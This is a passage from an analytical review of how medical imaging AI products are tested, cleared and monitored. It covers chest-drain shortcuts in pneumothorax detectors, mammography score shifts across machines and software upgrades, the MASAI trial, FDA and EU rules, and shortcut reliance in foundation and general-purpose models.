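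The test was less able to detect the opposite mistake, a false alarm in a patient with a drain and no collapsed lung, which had made the prototype fail in Munich. Restricting the analysis to patients without drains excludes everyone in whom this mistake could occur. In the full set, these patients are only 7.5% of those without a simple collapse, so they have little effect on the average. The product's AUC for telling a simple collapse from this group could be as low as about 0.81 without changing any figure in the first two rows of the table. Separate results for patients with drains would show whether the product makes this mistake.

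Nine of the eleven authors worked for the vendor, Annalise.ai, or were seconded to it: Seah, Tang, Buchlak, Milne, Holt, Ahmad, Lambert, Brotchie and Jones. The company also funded the work, and Jones was one of the three radiologists who labelled the images. The other two authors, Esmaili and Oakden-Rayner, declared no competing interests. The test is somewhat more credible because the person who discovered the drain problem took part, but someone with no stake in the result should repeat it.

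### Did the labels protect the chest X-ray product?

Seah and colleagues credit the result to the long list of findings the company trained the product on, which included drains, air under the skin and fractures as separate findings. Of the four properties tested, only whether the patient was upright had no label, and AUC fell furthest among patients who were not upright. They call this circumstantial evidence. It is weak because collapsed lungs are also harder to see when a patient is lying down, so performance might have dropped in that group even if the product had been trained with a label for position.

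Even with a separate label, drains can still predict the disease in the training images, so a model can still improve its training performance by using them. Learning to report drains might even strengthen the shortcut, much as encoding age more clearly made results more uneven in Brown and colleagues' biased data.

The labels at least let developers count how often drains and disease coincide, balance the training images and report results separately for patients without drains.

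Seah and colleagues suggest that the company's product may also have resisted the shortcut because it detected collapsed lungs so well that a drain could add little. They suspect that findings the product detects less well could suffer more. Separating the explanations would require training the same network twice on the same images, once with the extra labels and once without.

The test patients also came from the same population as the training patients, though no patient appeared in both groups. This matters because the drain gap in the Stanford-trained research models widened on NIH images. The Annalise CXR result shows that a product can avoid the drain problem on patients similar to those it was trained on. Showing the same for other populations would require an external test with drains labelled.

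### A software upgrade on the mammography machines

A product can do well in a large test and still perform differently when conditions change. This happened with Mia, a breast-screening product from Kheiron. In a test on 275,900 cases from seven sites and four makes of mammography machine, screening with Mia as one of the two readers was at least as good as ordinary double reading, within the margins set for the test. Researchers then tried Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women in Grampian, Scotland.

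At the threshold fixed in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But it had not previously been evaluated on this model of machine, and its threshold did not suit the new scores. The researchers gave a sample of local results to the company, which set a new threshold.

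They then noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the period. Four of the five machines had received software upgrades on different dates, and each machine's rate rose after its own upgrade. With the new threshold, the monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% under the new software, although Mia itself had not changed. The radiologists who read the same images first showed no comparable jump, with monthly rates of 3.8% to 6.9% before and 2.5% to 7.9% after.

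The model recalls a woman if her mammogram's score reaches a set threshold. If an upgrade alters every image slightly, the share of women recalled can rise steeply even though the model, the threshold and the women's health are unchanged. For example, with a threshold of 0.29, a woman whose score would have been 0.25 before the upgrade is recalled if it becomes 0.35 afterward.

In this case, the fourth premise of the narrowness argument fails, that conditions stay the same or people notice when they change. The upgrade is by far the most likely cause because the machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women or the season would not have followed that schedule. The case shows that Mia's score depended on how the machine rendered the breast as well as on the breast itself, but it does not show that Mia had learned a shortcut during training.

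With one threshold for the old software and another for the new, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women in the test data and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first radiologist recalled 5.4% and flagged 261. The repair therefore worked, although Mia would have recalled more than twice as many women as the radiologist. Setting the thresholds also required enough confirmed cancers, which a smaller screening service might lack.

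### One product on three makes of machine

In Scotland the change produced too many alarms, which staff would soon notice. Too few alarms are more dangerous. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found this problem at six screening sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine.

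| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score of cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screening cancers missed at the shared threshold | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Screening cancers missed at the machine's own threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

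Each site used one make of machine at a time, so differences between the sites' patients could explain some of the difference in scores, but probably not much of it. The gap of about ten points in average score remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other details, and radiologists had found cancer at least as often on the Philips machines as on the others.

The cause of the difference in scores is less certain. An iCAD executive told Blum and colleagues that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which could explain it. They also mention image processing and other technical differences as possible causes. The product was licensed for all three makes, and the screening programme had not known that scores differed between them. A radiologist used to cancers scoring around 75 might dismiss one from a Philips machine that scored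 28.

Separate thresholds helped only partly. Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machine remained poor and that some machines may be unsuitable for the product. They have very strong evidence that scores differ between machines, but weaker evidence that the product ranks Philips patients less well. With separate thresholds, the product caught 27 of 35 cancers on Philips machines and 65 of 74 on Siemens machines, including cancers diagnosed within a year of a clear screening result. Chance could explain that difference. The team also chose the thresholds on the same patients they used to test them, which tends to make results look better than they are. They simulated the product working alone, whereas iCAD intends it to assist a radiologist.

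### Large tests that went well

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in 2026, tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service. Of the women found to have cancer over 39 months of follow-up, the system had flagged 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. The system's specificity was 94.3%, slightly below the reader's 95.2% but within the study's preset margin. There were no systematic differences between demographic groups.

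The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patient care. They found that the scores had shifted and the threshold needed resetting. This was a milder version of the problem in Grampian.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a test of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara on 100,000 examinations from Siemens machines and 100,000 from Hologic machines. Transpara performed well overall, but its AUC fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest. This drop need not involve a shortcut, since dense tissue can hide tumours from radiologists too, but a hospital would still want to know about such a gap in local performance.

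The failures in Grampian and St. Gallen were both visible in the share of women flagged, which anyone can calculate without knowing who has cancer. This favours the narrowness argument. The share is easy to track when a product returns one number per mammogram, but somebody has to track it separately for each machine. In St. Gallen the overall share was 18.6%, and nobody could have told from that figure that the share on the Philips machines was only 5.0%.

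## Approval files, clinical trials and monitoring after release

Regulators can demand such tracking because a company needs permission to sell diagnostic software in the United States or the European Union. The permission covers an intended use, which is a statement of what the product does, for which patients and for which users. Regulators judge the company's evidence against that statement, so they rely on the task being narrow from the start.

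The FDA (2026) cleared one such product, CXRDetectAI from the Texas company NeurocareAI, on July 8. It looks for collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs in frontal chest X-rays of adults. It tags each X-ray "critical" or "routine" so radiologists can read the suspicious ones first. It does not mark the image, and nobody is supposed to diagnose from the tag alone. The FDA form for another product, qXR-PTX-PE, describes its use in nearly the same words.

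NeurocareAI took the 510(k) route, under which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For comparison, it chose Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, a Korean product cleared in 2021. In a very short comparison of the two technologies, the company states that both contain an AI algorithm and triage software. It assumes that the proprietary algorithms differ but argues that this raises no new safety questions. This applies the narrowness argument to regulation. If two products take the same images, give the same kind of answer and pass similar tests, nobody has to compare what happens inside them.

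The modest use also limits the harm from a mistake, because an X-ray that CXRDetectAI wrongly tags "routine" stays in the queue and a radiologist still reads it. But the patient may wait longer, so Robbins's claim that a false negative leaves the patient no worse off does not quite hold. If a radiologist needs two minutes per X-ray and first reads ten flagged ones that arrived later, the patient whose collapsed lung was missed waits 20 minutes longer than without the software.

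A bounded use does not require a narrow model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports the clearance of a product that is built on a foundation model and detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The stated use limits what the company may claim, but American doctors may use a cleared device in other ways.

### One clearance summary in detail

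US rules for triage software already require some of what shortcut researchers recommend. The regulation, which Innolitics reprints with its copy of the Lunit file, requires enough test cases from important subsets, including those defined by "clinically relevant confounders" and by how the images were made.

NeurocareAI tested CXRDetectAI on 839 existing X-rays from the data supplier Segmed, separate from the product's training images. Three radiologists decided which X-rays showed disease. To pass, the product needed an AUC above 0.95 and a sensitivity and specificity above 80%, including the lower ends of their confidence intervals. For collapsed lung, it had an AUC of 0.979, found 185 of 190 cases and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 649 X-rays.

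The company reports these results separately by age, sex, race, manufacturer, size of the collapse and other findings in the image. It also splits them by source (five regions of the country and a teleradiology service) but does not give the number of hospitals.

It does not report chest drains separately. They presumably belong to a group called "medical devices", which could also include pacemakers and other hardware. The published percentages and intervals are precise enough to recover the counts for this group, and subtraction gives the counts for everyone else.

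| | Collapsed lungs flagged | Other X-rays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Device visible | 132 of 134 (98.5%) | 9 of 87 (10.3%) |
| No device visible | 53 of 56 (94.6%) | 12 of 562 (2.1%) |
| All | 185 of 190 (97.4%) | 21 of 649 (3.2%) |

Devices were a strong clue in this test set, where a rule based only on whether a device was visible would have an AUC of 0.79. The second row is in effect a test on undrained patients, because it covers only patients with no visible device, provided that the labellers counted drains as devices. The product found nearly all of the collapsed lungs in these patients. Chance could explain the small gap between 94.6% and 98.5%, although with only 56 cases the true miss rate in these patients could be as high as 15%.

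The false alarms are more worrying because they were five times as common when a device was visible. The Munich prototype made the same mistake with patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung. The difference was even larger for fluid around the lungs, where the product wrongly flagged 29 of 115 X-rays with a device and 8 of 477 without one. NeurocareAI attributes this to devices that look like disease. Patients with devices are also sicker and more often X-rayed lying down, so these figures don't show whether the model responds to the devices themselves. Separate results for drains and pacemakers would help, because only a drain suggests a collapsed lung.

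Specificity for fluid was 74.8% in the device group, below the 80% target the company had set for the whole test. The company argues that a clinician reads every image anyway, and the FDA cleared the product. A narrow use can therefore make weak performance in a subgroup easier to measure, but it can also be used to excuse that performance.

The test set also repeats the pattern that Zech and colleagues found when they pooled data from two hospitals. The Midwest supplied 123 of the 190 X-rays with a collapsed lung but only 61 of the 649 without one. Ranking patients by source location alone would give an AUC of 0.85. A model could exploit this only if its training images had a similar pattern, and the public summary does not describe them. Within each location, however, the AUC was between 0.937 and 0.992, which a model that mainly recognised the location could not have achieved.

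Some groups were too small to judge. The records gave no race for about two thirds of the patients, and only 17 were recorded as Black. The AUC for collapsed lung in these 17 was 0.850, with a confidence interval from 0.591 to 1.000. NeurocareAI rightly calls this figure statistically fragile, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the product detects collapsed lungs in Black patients. The 190 collapses also included only 23 smaller than 3 cm, and the product missed two of them.

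### Older files, and the files as a body

The Lunit product used as the benchmark had passed a less revealing test. According to the 2021 summary that Innolitics reproduces, Lunit used X-rays from the NIH collection and from hospitals in India, including three hospitals for collapsed lung. The AUC for collapsed lung was 0.963. The summary does not give results by subgroup, so it does not show how the product did on patients with and without drains. Many NIH patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, so a product that relied on drains could have done well on those images, and the published test would not have revealed it. Nothing in the file suggests that Lunit's product did this.

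The same problem arises with BraveCX, a triage product whose detection of collapsed lung was tested on 3,245 images. Innolitics says the images came from the public collections from Boston, Stanford and the NIH. These are among the collections researchers used to train many of the models that turned out to use shortcuts.

A narrower intended use can remove a confounder before any testing. The pneumothorax product in Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System* is cleared only for X-rays in which the beam enters through the patient's back. Staff normally take these with the patient standing, whereas a portable machine at the bedside sends the beam in from the front. Within this use, the product has little opportunity to separate bedridden patients from those who can walk, but the restriction also excludes many of the sickest patients. The product's file also reports consistent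 results by sex, age, manufacturer, and the size and location of the collapse.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2021), the best-known early survey of such files, covers the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the companies reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. The summaries of 93 devices reported no test at more than one site, and only 17 of the 130 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Among devices whose test size was public, the median was 300 cases. CXRDetectAI's file is well above that standard.

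Progress across all devices has been slower than that one file suggests. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505. Of these studies, 41 were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised. Only 29% gave results by sex and 23% by age group.

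These surveys count what companies disclosed. FDA reviewers see the full application, so a subgroup missing from the summary may still have been tested. But an undisclosed result is of little use to a hospital choosing a product. Sex and age are also easy subgroups to check, and a file could report results for both in full without showing that a model detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them.

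### What a randomised trial adds

A clearance test measures a product's answers, but a randomised trial can measure what happens to patients when doctors use the product, including when they trust its answers too much or ignore them.

The largest such trial in breast screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI-supported process reduced the reading workload by 44%.

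An interim safety check covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the check showed only that detection had not fallen. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm.

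The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
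| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in the interval cancer rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI narrowly met this standard. The trial did find 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, as Lund University announced (82 compared with 93), but chance could easily produce such a difference (p = 0.41).

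The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the control group should have had about 76 more interval cancers than the AI group, but it had 11 more. Many of the extra cancers therefore probably grew more slowly, and radiologists either found them early or found cancers that might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these possibilities.

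The MASAI trial is strong evidence about Transpara's average performance, and about some aspects of its local performance, because the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. It provides no evidence about which features of a mammogram Transpara uses. A product that relied partly on a shortcut could have produced the same results, as long as the shortcut worked for Swedish women on the trial's equipment.

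### How far the MASAI result reaches

An expert comment in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists the trial's limitations. The trial took place in one country and used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, and the researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity.

The use of a single type of machine matters most for shortcuts. If every image carries the same scanner trace, the product cannot use it to tell women apart, and a trial cannot show how the product would respond to a different trace. A trial of ProFound AI on Siemens machines alone would not have revealed the low scores that Blum and colleagues found on Philips machines in Switzerland. But ProFound AI is a different product from Transpara, which has done well on images from both Siemens and Hologic machines.

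Technical checks do not fill this gap. A machine at one Swiss site was incompatible with ProFound AI until September 2023, so Blum and colleagues had to exclude 4,256 examinations. The Philips images were compatible, so nothing stopped the software from scoring them.

The MASAI result also comes from a single version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's reading rule, the share of these cancers with mammograms read by only one radiologist would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. The two versions gave the top score to about the same share of interval cancers, 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version looks like an improvement here, but a hospital that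 installs it is not using the software the trial tested.

A health service can reasonably apply MASAI's conclusion to similar women, equipment and radiologists. It needs a local test for a new make of machine. A country where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram needs a different comparison, because two radiologists read each one in MASAI's control group.

### Drift checks

Neither a clearance test nor a trial covers changes that happen after it ends. Hospitals can watch for drift, a change in the images or patients a product is used on, by tracking the share of images it flags, the spread of its scores, or simple image properties such as brightness.

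Such checks are good at catching sudden shifts like the one after the mammography upgrade in Scotland. Suppose a hypothetical service reads 1,000 mammograms a month with a product that flags 10% of them. The number of flags would vary by chance, but it would stay between about 72 and 128 in nearly every month. If an upgrade doubled the rate to 20%, staff would see around 200 flags a month and could react within weeks.

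A loss of sensitivity is much harder to detect. Suppose six of the 1,000 women have cancer, and the product's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. It then flags about one fewer woman a month, a change too small to distinguish from normal variation. To detect the loss, the service has to compare the product's results with later diagnoses, some of which come only after two years.

Drift checks also look for change, but many shortcuts are present from the first day. A collapsed-lung model that relies on chest drains will flag a steady share of X-rays as long as the hospital treats patients the same way. Monitoring therefore has to compare the model's results with the clearance or trial data, not with its first month in the hospital. Such a comparison showed that Google's mammography system needed a new threshold in Britain, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for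 breast cancer screening* concludes that such systems need continuous monitoring.

### Why a missed diagnosis may never be reported

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as certain malfunctions. Reporting works best for visible failures, such as when a program crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient.

Before anyone reports a collapsed lung that the software missed, someone must discover the collapse and look up how the software tagged the earlier X-ray. A wrong "routine" tag looks no different from the thousands of correct ones. They must then blame the software, although a radiologist also read the image and the company never offered the tag as a way to rule out disease. Even then, one miss is not clearly a malfunction, because a product with a sensitivity of 97.4% should miss about one in 38 collapsed lungs. Only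 a pattern across many patients would reveal a shortcut, and each hospital sees a small part of it.

The narrow use that makes a product easier to approve also makes its mistakes harder to attribute. This is less true of false alarms, which annoy the staff who handle them.

Regulators and companies withdraw or correct some AI devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Some wrong answers are therefore noticed, but recalls cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many wrong answers went unnoticed. The 890 devices without a recall include both reliable products and ones that nobody has checked closely.

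### US guidance on changing products

American rules are moving from a single check before sale towards supervision throughout a product's life. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that recommends this approach and gives examples of what companies should submit. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, which has lower priority than its A-list. FDA guidance sets out the agency's thinking but, unlike the regulation on triage software, does not bind companies.

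Another part of the FDA's guidance, which is final, lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can later make the changes it covers without applying again for each one.

This could let a company retrain its model sooner after discovering a shortcut. But a plan that only requires the model to pass the old test again would miss the kind of difference that D'Amour and colleagues found between their retina models. Requiring results for each scanner and for known confounders would make such a difference more likely to be detected.

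The FDA has not settled its approach to generative AI devices, which produce text or images instead of choosing from a fixed list. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### The EU exemption for a "narrow procedural task"

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains something close to the narrowness argument. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, but Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk of harm. One ground for exemption is that the system performs "a narrow procedural task". The recitals give examples such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicate applications.

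The exemption does not cover a model that answers only "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", even though its task is narrow. A system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the exemption applies only to these. Article 6(1) covers products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, including the one on medical devices, and need an outside body to assess them. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that most AI medical devices need such an assessment and are therefore automatically high-risk. Some low-risk devices that companies may certify themselves can avoid this classification.

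"Narrow" also has a different meaning in the act. The act's test is whether a system could materially influence a decision or cause harm, whereas the narrowness argument concerns how few answers a model can give. Robbins's software for emergency calls answers only yes or no, but it falls under Annex III, which lists systems that evaluate and classify such calls. The developer could try to claim the exemption but would probably fail, since a wrong answer can delay an ambulance.

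Industry groups asked for device law alone to govern medical devices, and the European Parliament proposed a version of this, but the final compromise rejected it. The Parliament adopted the law amending the AI Act on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Taylor Wessing's account of the agreement that preceded the vote. Device law applies in the meantime. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and limit the AI Act's role.

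Article 10, one of the postponed duties, bears directly on shortcuts. It requires training and test data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A company that took this seriously would test a mammography product on each make of machine it supports. Outsiders may struggle to verify that it did, because EU device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software. Without access to the European file, they also could not reconstruct the results for patients without drains.

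### Which shortcuts each check would probably catch

No study has put models with known shortcuts through these regimes to see which ones pass. The table is therefore an inference from how each check works and from documented failures.

| Shortcut or change | Clearance test | Randomised trial | Drift checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker used by one training hospital | Likely, if the test images come from other hospitals | Likely to show as a poor result at other hospitals | Possible, if staff compare scores with the original test |
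| Chest drain | Only with separate results for undrained patients | Only if the trial measures benefit to undiagnosed patients | Unlikely |
| Portable X-ray machine | Only with comparisons among portable X-rays | May show as little benefit, without the cause | Unlikely |
| New scanner or software upgrade | No, if it comes after the test | Only if it happens during the trial | Likely, if staff track each machine |

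The US regulation on triage software is the only one of these rules that explicitly calls for test groups defined by confounders, and it leaves the choice of confounders largely to the company and the reviewer. In CXRDetectAI's file, the company grouped its X-rays by visible devices and got an informative result, but it did so years after researchers had published the drain problem, and it did not have to separate drains from pacemakers. There would be no test group for a cue that nobody has yet described. The EU's duty to use representative data would not create one, since a company can collect images from every kind of hospital without ever splitting them by that cue.

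## Comparisons with broader models

Models with a narrow task made nearly all of the mistakes described so far. A broader model might have made the same mistakes on the same images, so these cases do not show that narrowness caused them or helped people find them. Judging the effect of narrowness requires comparing narrow and broad models on how much they rely on shortcuts and how hard they are to check.

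A model can be broad in its training or in the range of questions it answers. The argument that a narrow task makes a model checkable is about the range of questions. Foundation models are broad in their training, but developers often add a small classifier that answers a single question, so the finished system still has a narrow task. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 is broad in both ways, since users can ask it anything about any image.

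### Learning from images and reports

Vision-language pretraining teaches a model which texts belong with which images. One network turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each radiologist's report. In the standard method, CLIP, training makes each X-ray's list resemble that of its own report more than those of other reports. The loss for X-ray i is

−ln( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ) ),

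where s_ij is the similarity between X-ray i and report j, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. With two reports and τ = 0.1, similarities of 0.8 for the right report and 0.2 for the wrong one give a loss of 0.002, while equal similarities give 0.69.

CLIP treats every other patient's report as a wrong match, even if that patient has the same disease. MedCLIP, a medical version, instead uses a medical vocabulary to calculate how similar an image and a text should be.

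There are two common ways to get a diagnosis from such a model. In zero-shot use, the software compares the X-ray with two phrases, such as "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", and converts the similarities into a probability. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers from a frozen model, meaning one whose own parameters no longer change. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

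where z is the image's list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b.

Radiologists' reports mention drains as well as collapsed lungs, so a pretrained model may represent the two separately. This could help a classifier tell them apart, but it also makes the drain easy to use as a shortcut. Kina and Petersen argue that this is why foundation models do not solve the shortcut problem. A classifier can still rely on any feature that is recognisable in the image and correlates with the label in its training data.

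### Chest drains in broader models

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six CLIP-type models zero-shot on NIH X-rays. Five detected collapsed lungs better when the patients had drains. Their adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.09 to 0.30 higher for these patients. The abstract reports this effect for all six models, but the results section lists CXR-CLIP as an exception. The exception is little evidence of robustness, since CXR-CLIP was slightly worse than guessing at detecting collapsed lungs on Boston X-rays (AUC 0.45).

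The six models were also poorly calibrated. Three of them gave every patient a probability close to 0.5, although two of the three ranked patients fairly well.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, August 2026) examined MedCLIP with linear probes, which were trained on 69,625 NIH X-rays and tested on 25,596 others. The final probe was overconfident, but its AUC for collapsed lung was similar in patients with drains (0.840) and without them (0.812). The CheXNet copy had a much larger gap, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77.

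The two pairs of figures measure different things. Oakden-Rayner had labelled drains only in patients with a collapsed lung, so the comparison patients were not split by whether they had a drain. Pedersen and colleagues split both groups and compared patients only with others of the same drain status, so the presence of a drain could not affect the ranking.

A hypothetical model gives two points for a drain and one point for a collapsed lung that it detects. It detects 60% of collapsed lungs and has no false positives. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 10% have a drain.

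| Comparison patients | AUC, collapsed lung with a drain | AUC, collapsed lung without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Split by drain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Not split | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The drain counts for more than the disease in this model, yet the first method shows no gap at all.

A drain shortcut would show up in how often the model correctly ranks an ill patient above one who is not ill when only one of them has a drain. Pedersen and colleagues do not report this figure separately, and it cannot be worked out from their overall AUC of 0.839. Given their patient numbers, that AUC is equally consistent with a model that ranks 85% of these pairs correctly whichever patient has the drain and with one that ranks 95% correctly when the ill patient has it and 64% when the other patient does.

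The drain labels are doubtful too. For patients without a collapsed lung, they came from a network that had been trained to spot drains only in patients with a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found a visible drain in three that were labelled as having none. The five seem to be striking examples rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The network may also have labelled drains that weren't there, since it found them in 46% of the patients without a collapsed lung, whereas Olesen and colleagues had counted 15% to 23% in their Stanford sample.

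Kina and Petersen come closer to a direct comparison by training narrow and broad models on the same Stanford X-rays, in which drains and collapsed lungs usually appeared together. The narrow model was DenseNet-121, pretrained on everyday photographs and then fully retrained on the X-rays. The broad models were two frozen foundation models for medical images, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, each with a small trained classifier on top. The table gives separate AUCs for patients in whom the drain pointed to the right answer and those in whom it pointed to the wrong one.

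| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right, recalibrated | Wrong, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

Drains skewed the foundation models' predictions much less than DenseNet-121's, but the effect was still substantial. The difference may come from freezing the foundation models rather than from their wider training. A classifier on a frozen model can only recombine that model's outputs, whereas retraining a whole network lets all its layers specialise in drains. Freezing DenseNet-121 as well, or retraining the foundation models, would distinguish between the two explanations. The test sets were also small, and the drain labels came from software.

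The last two columns show the effect of the recalibration described earlier, which adjusts scores as if both groups had the same prevalence. It converts each score to odds and divides them by the odds of disease in the patient's group. Among patients with a drain, three in four are ill, so the odds of disease are 3, and a score of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3). In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group, giving ill and healthy patients equal weight.

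Recalibration works on a frozen model because it changes only the output. But it overshot with the foundation models, which then did better when relying on the drain would give the wrong diagnosis. Kina and Petersen's other method penalises the classifier during training if patients with the same diagnosis get different average scores with and without a drain. Unlike recalibration, it needs drain labels only for the training images, not for each new patient. With MedImageInsight it gave 0.77 and 0.89, so it overshot as well.

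### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and hospitals differ in their stains, scanners and laboratory routines. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measures how strongly these differences affect the numbers a foundation model uses to represent an image. For each image, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar numbers. Their Robustness Index is the ratio of matches on cancer type to matches on hospital among these similar images. Only Virchow2 scored above one, meaning that similar images matched on cancer type more often than on hospital.

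*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes that study and a later one. For all but one of the ten models in the first study, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. The hospital information also affected diagnosis, since errors could be traced to misleading similarities between images from the same hospital.

The later study, by Kömen and others, gave 20 models robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and found none fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), which is a point in favour of broad training. But the models may also have differed in other ways, and the study compared broad models only with one another. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' numbers for the hospital, even together, did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models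 via fine-tuning* described further training of ten models, including Virchow2, to make them more robust, and a benchmark with tissue from 34 medical centres.

### Do general-purpose models use the image?

A general-purpose model receives a question as well as an image, and the question's wording can reveal the answer. This allows a kind of shortcut that an image classifier cannot have, because it receives only an image.

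Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) accounts for guessing in its test of 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, where guessing would give 20%. With the text alone, it therefore kept nearly two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

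The wording of the answer options can also help a model answer correctly. Wang and colleagues tested 13 configurations of open models on six sets of medical image questions. Accuracy averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. In some questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and removing this cue lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

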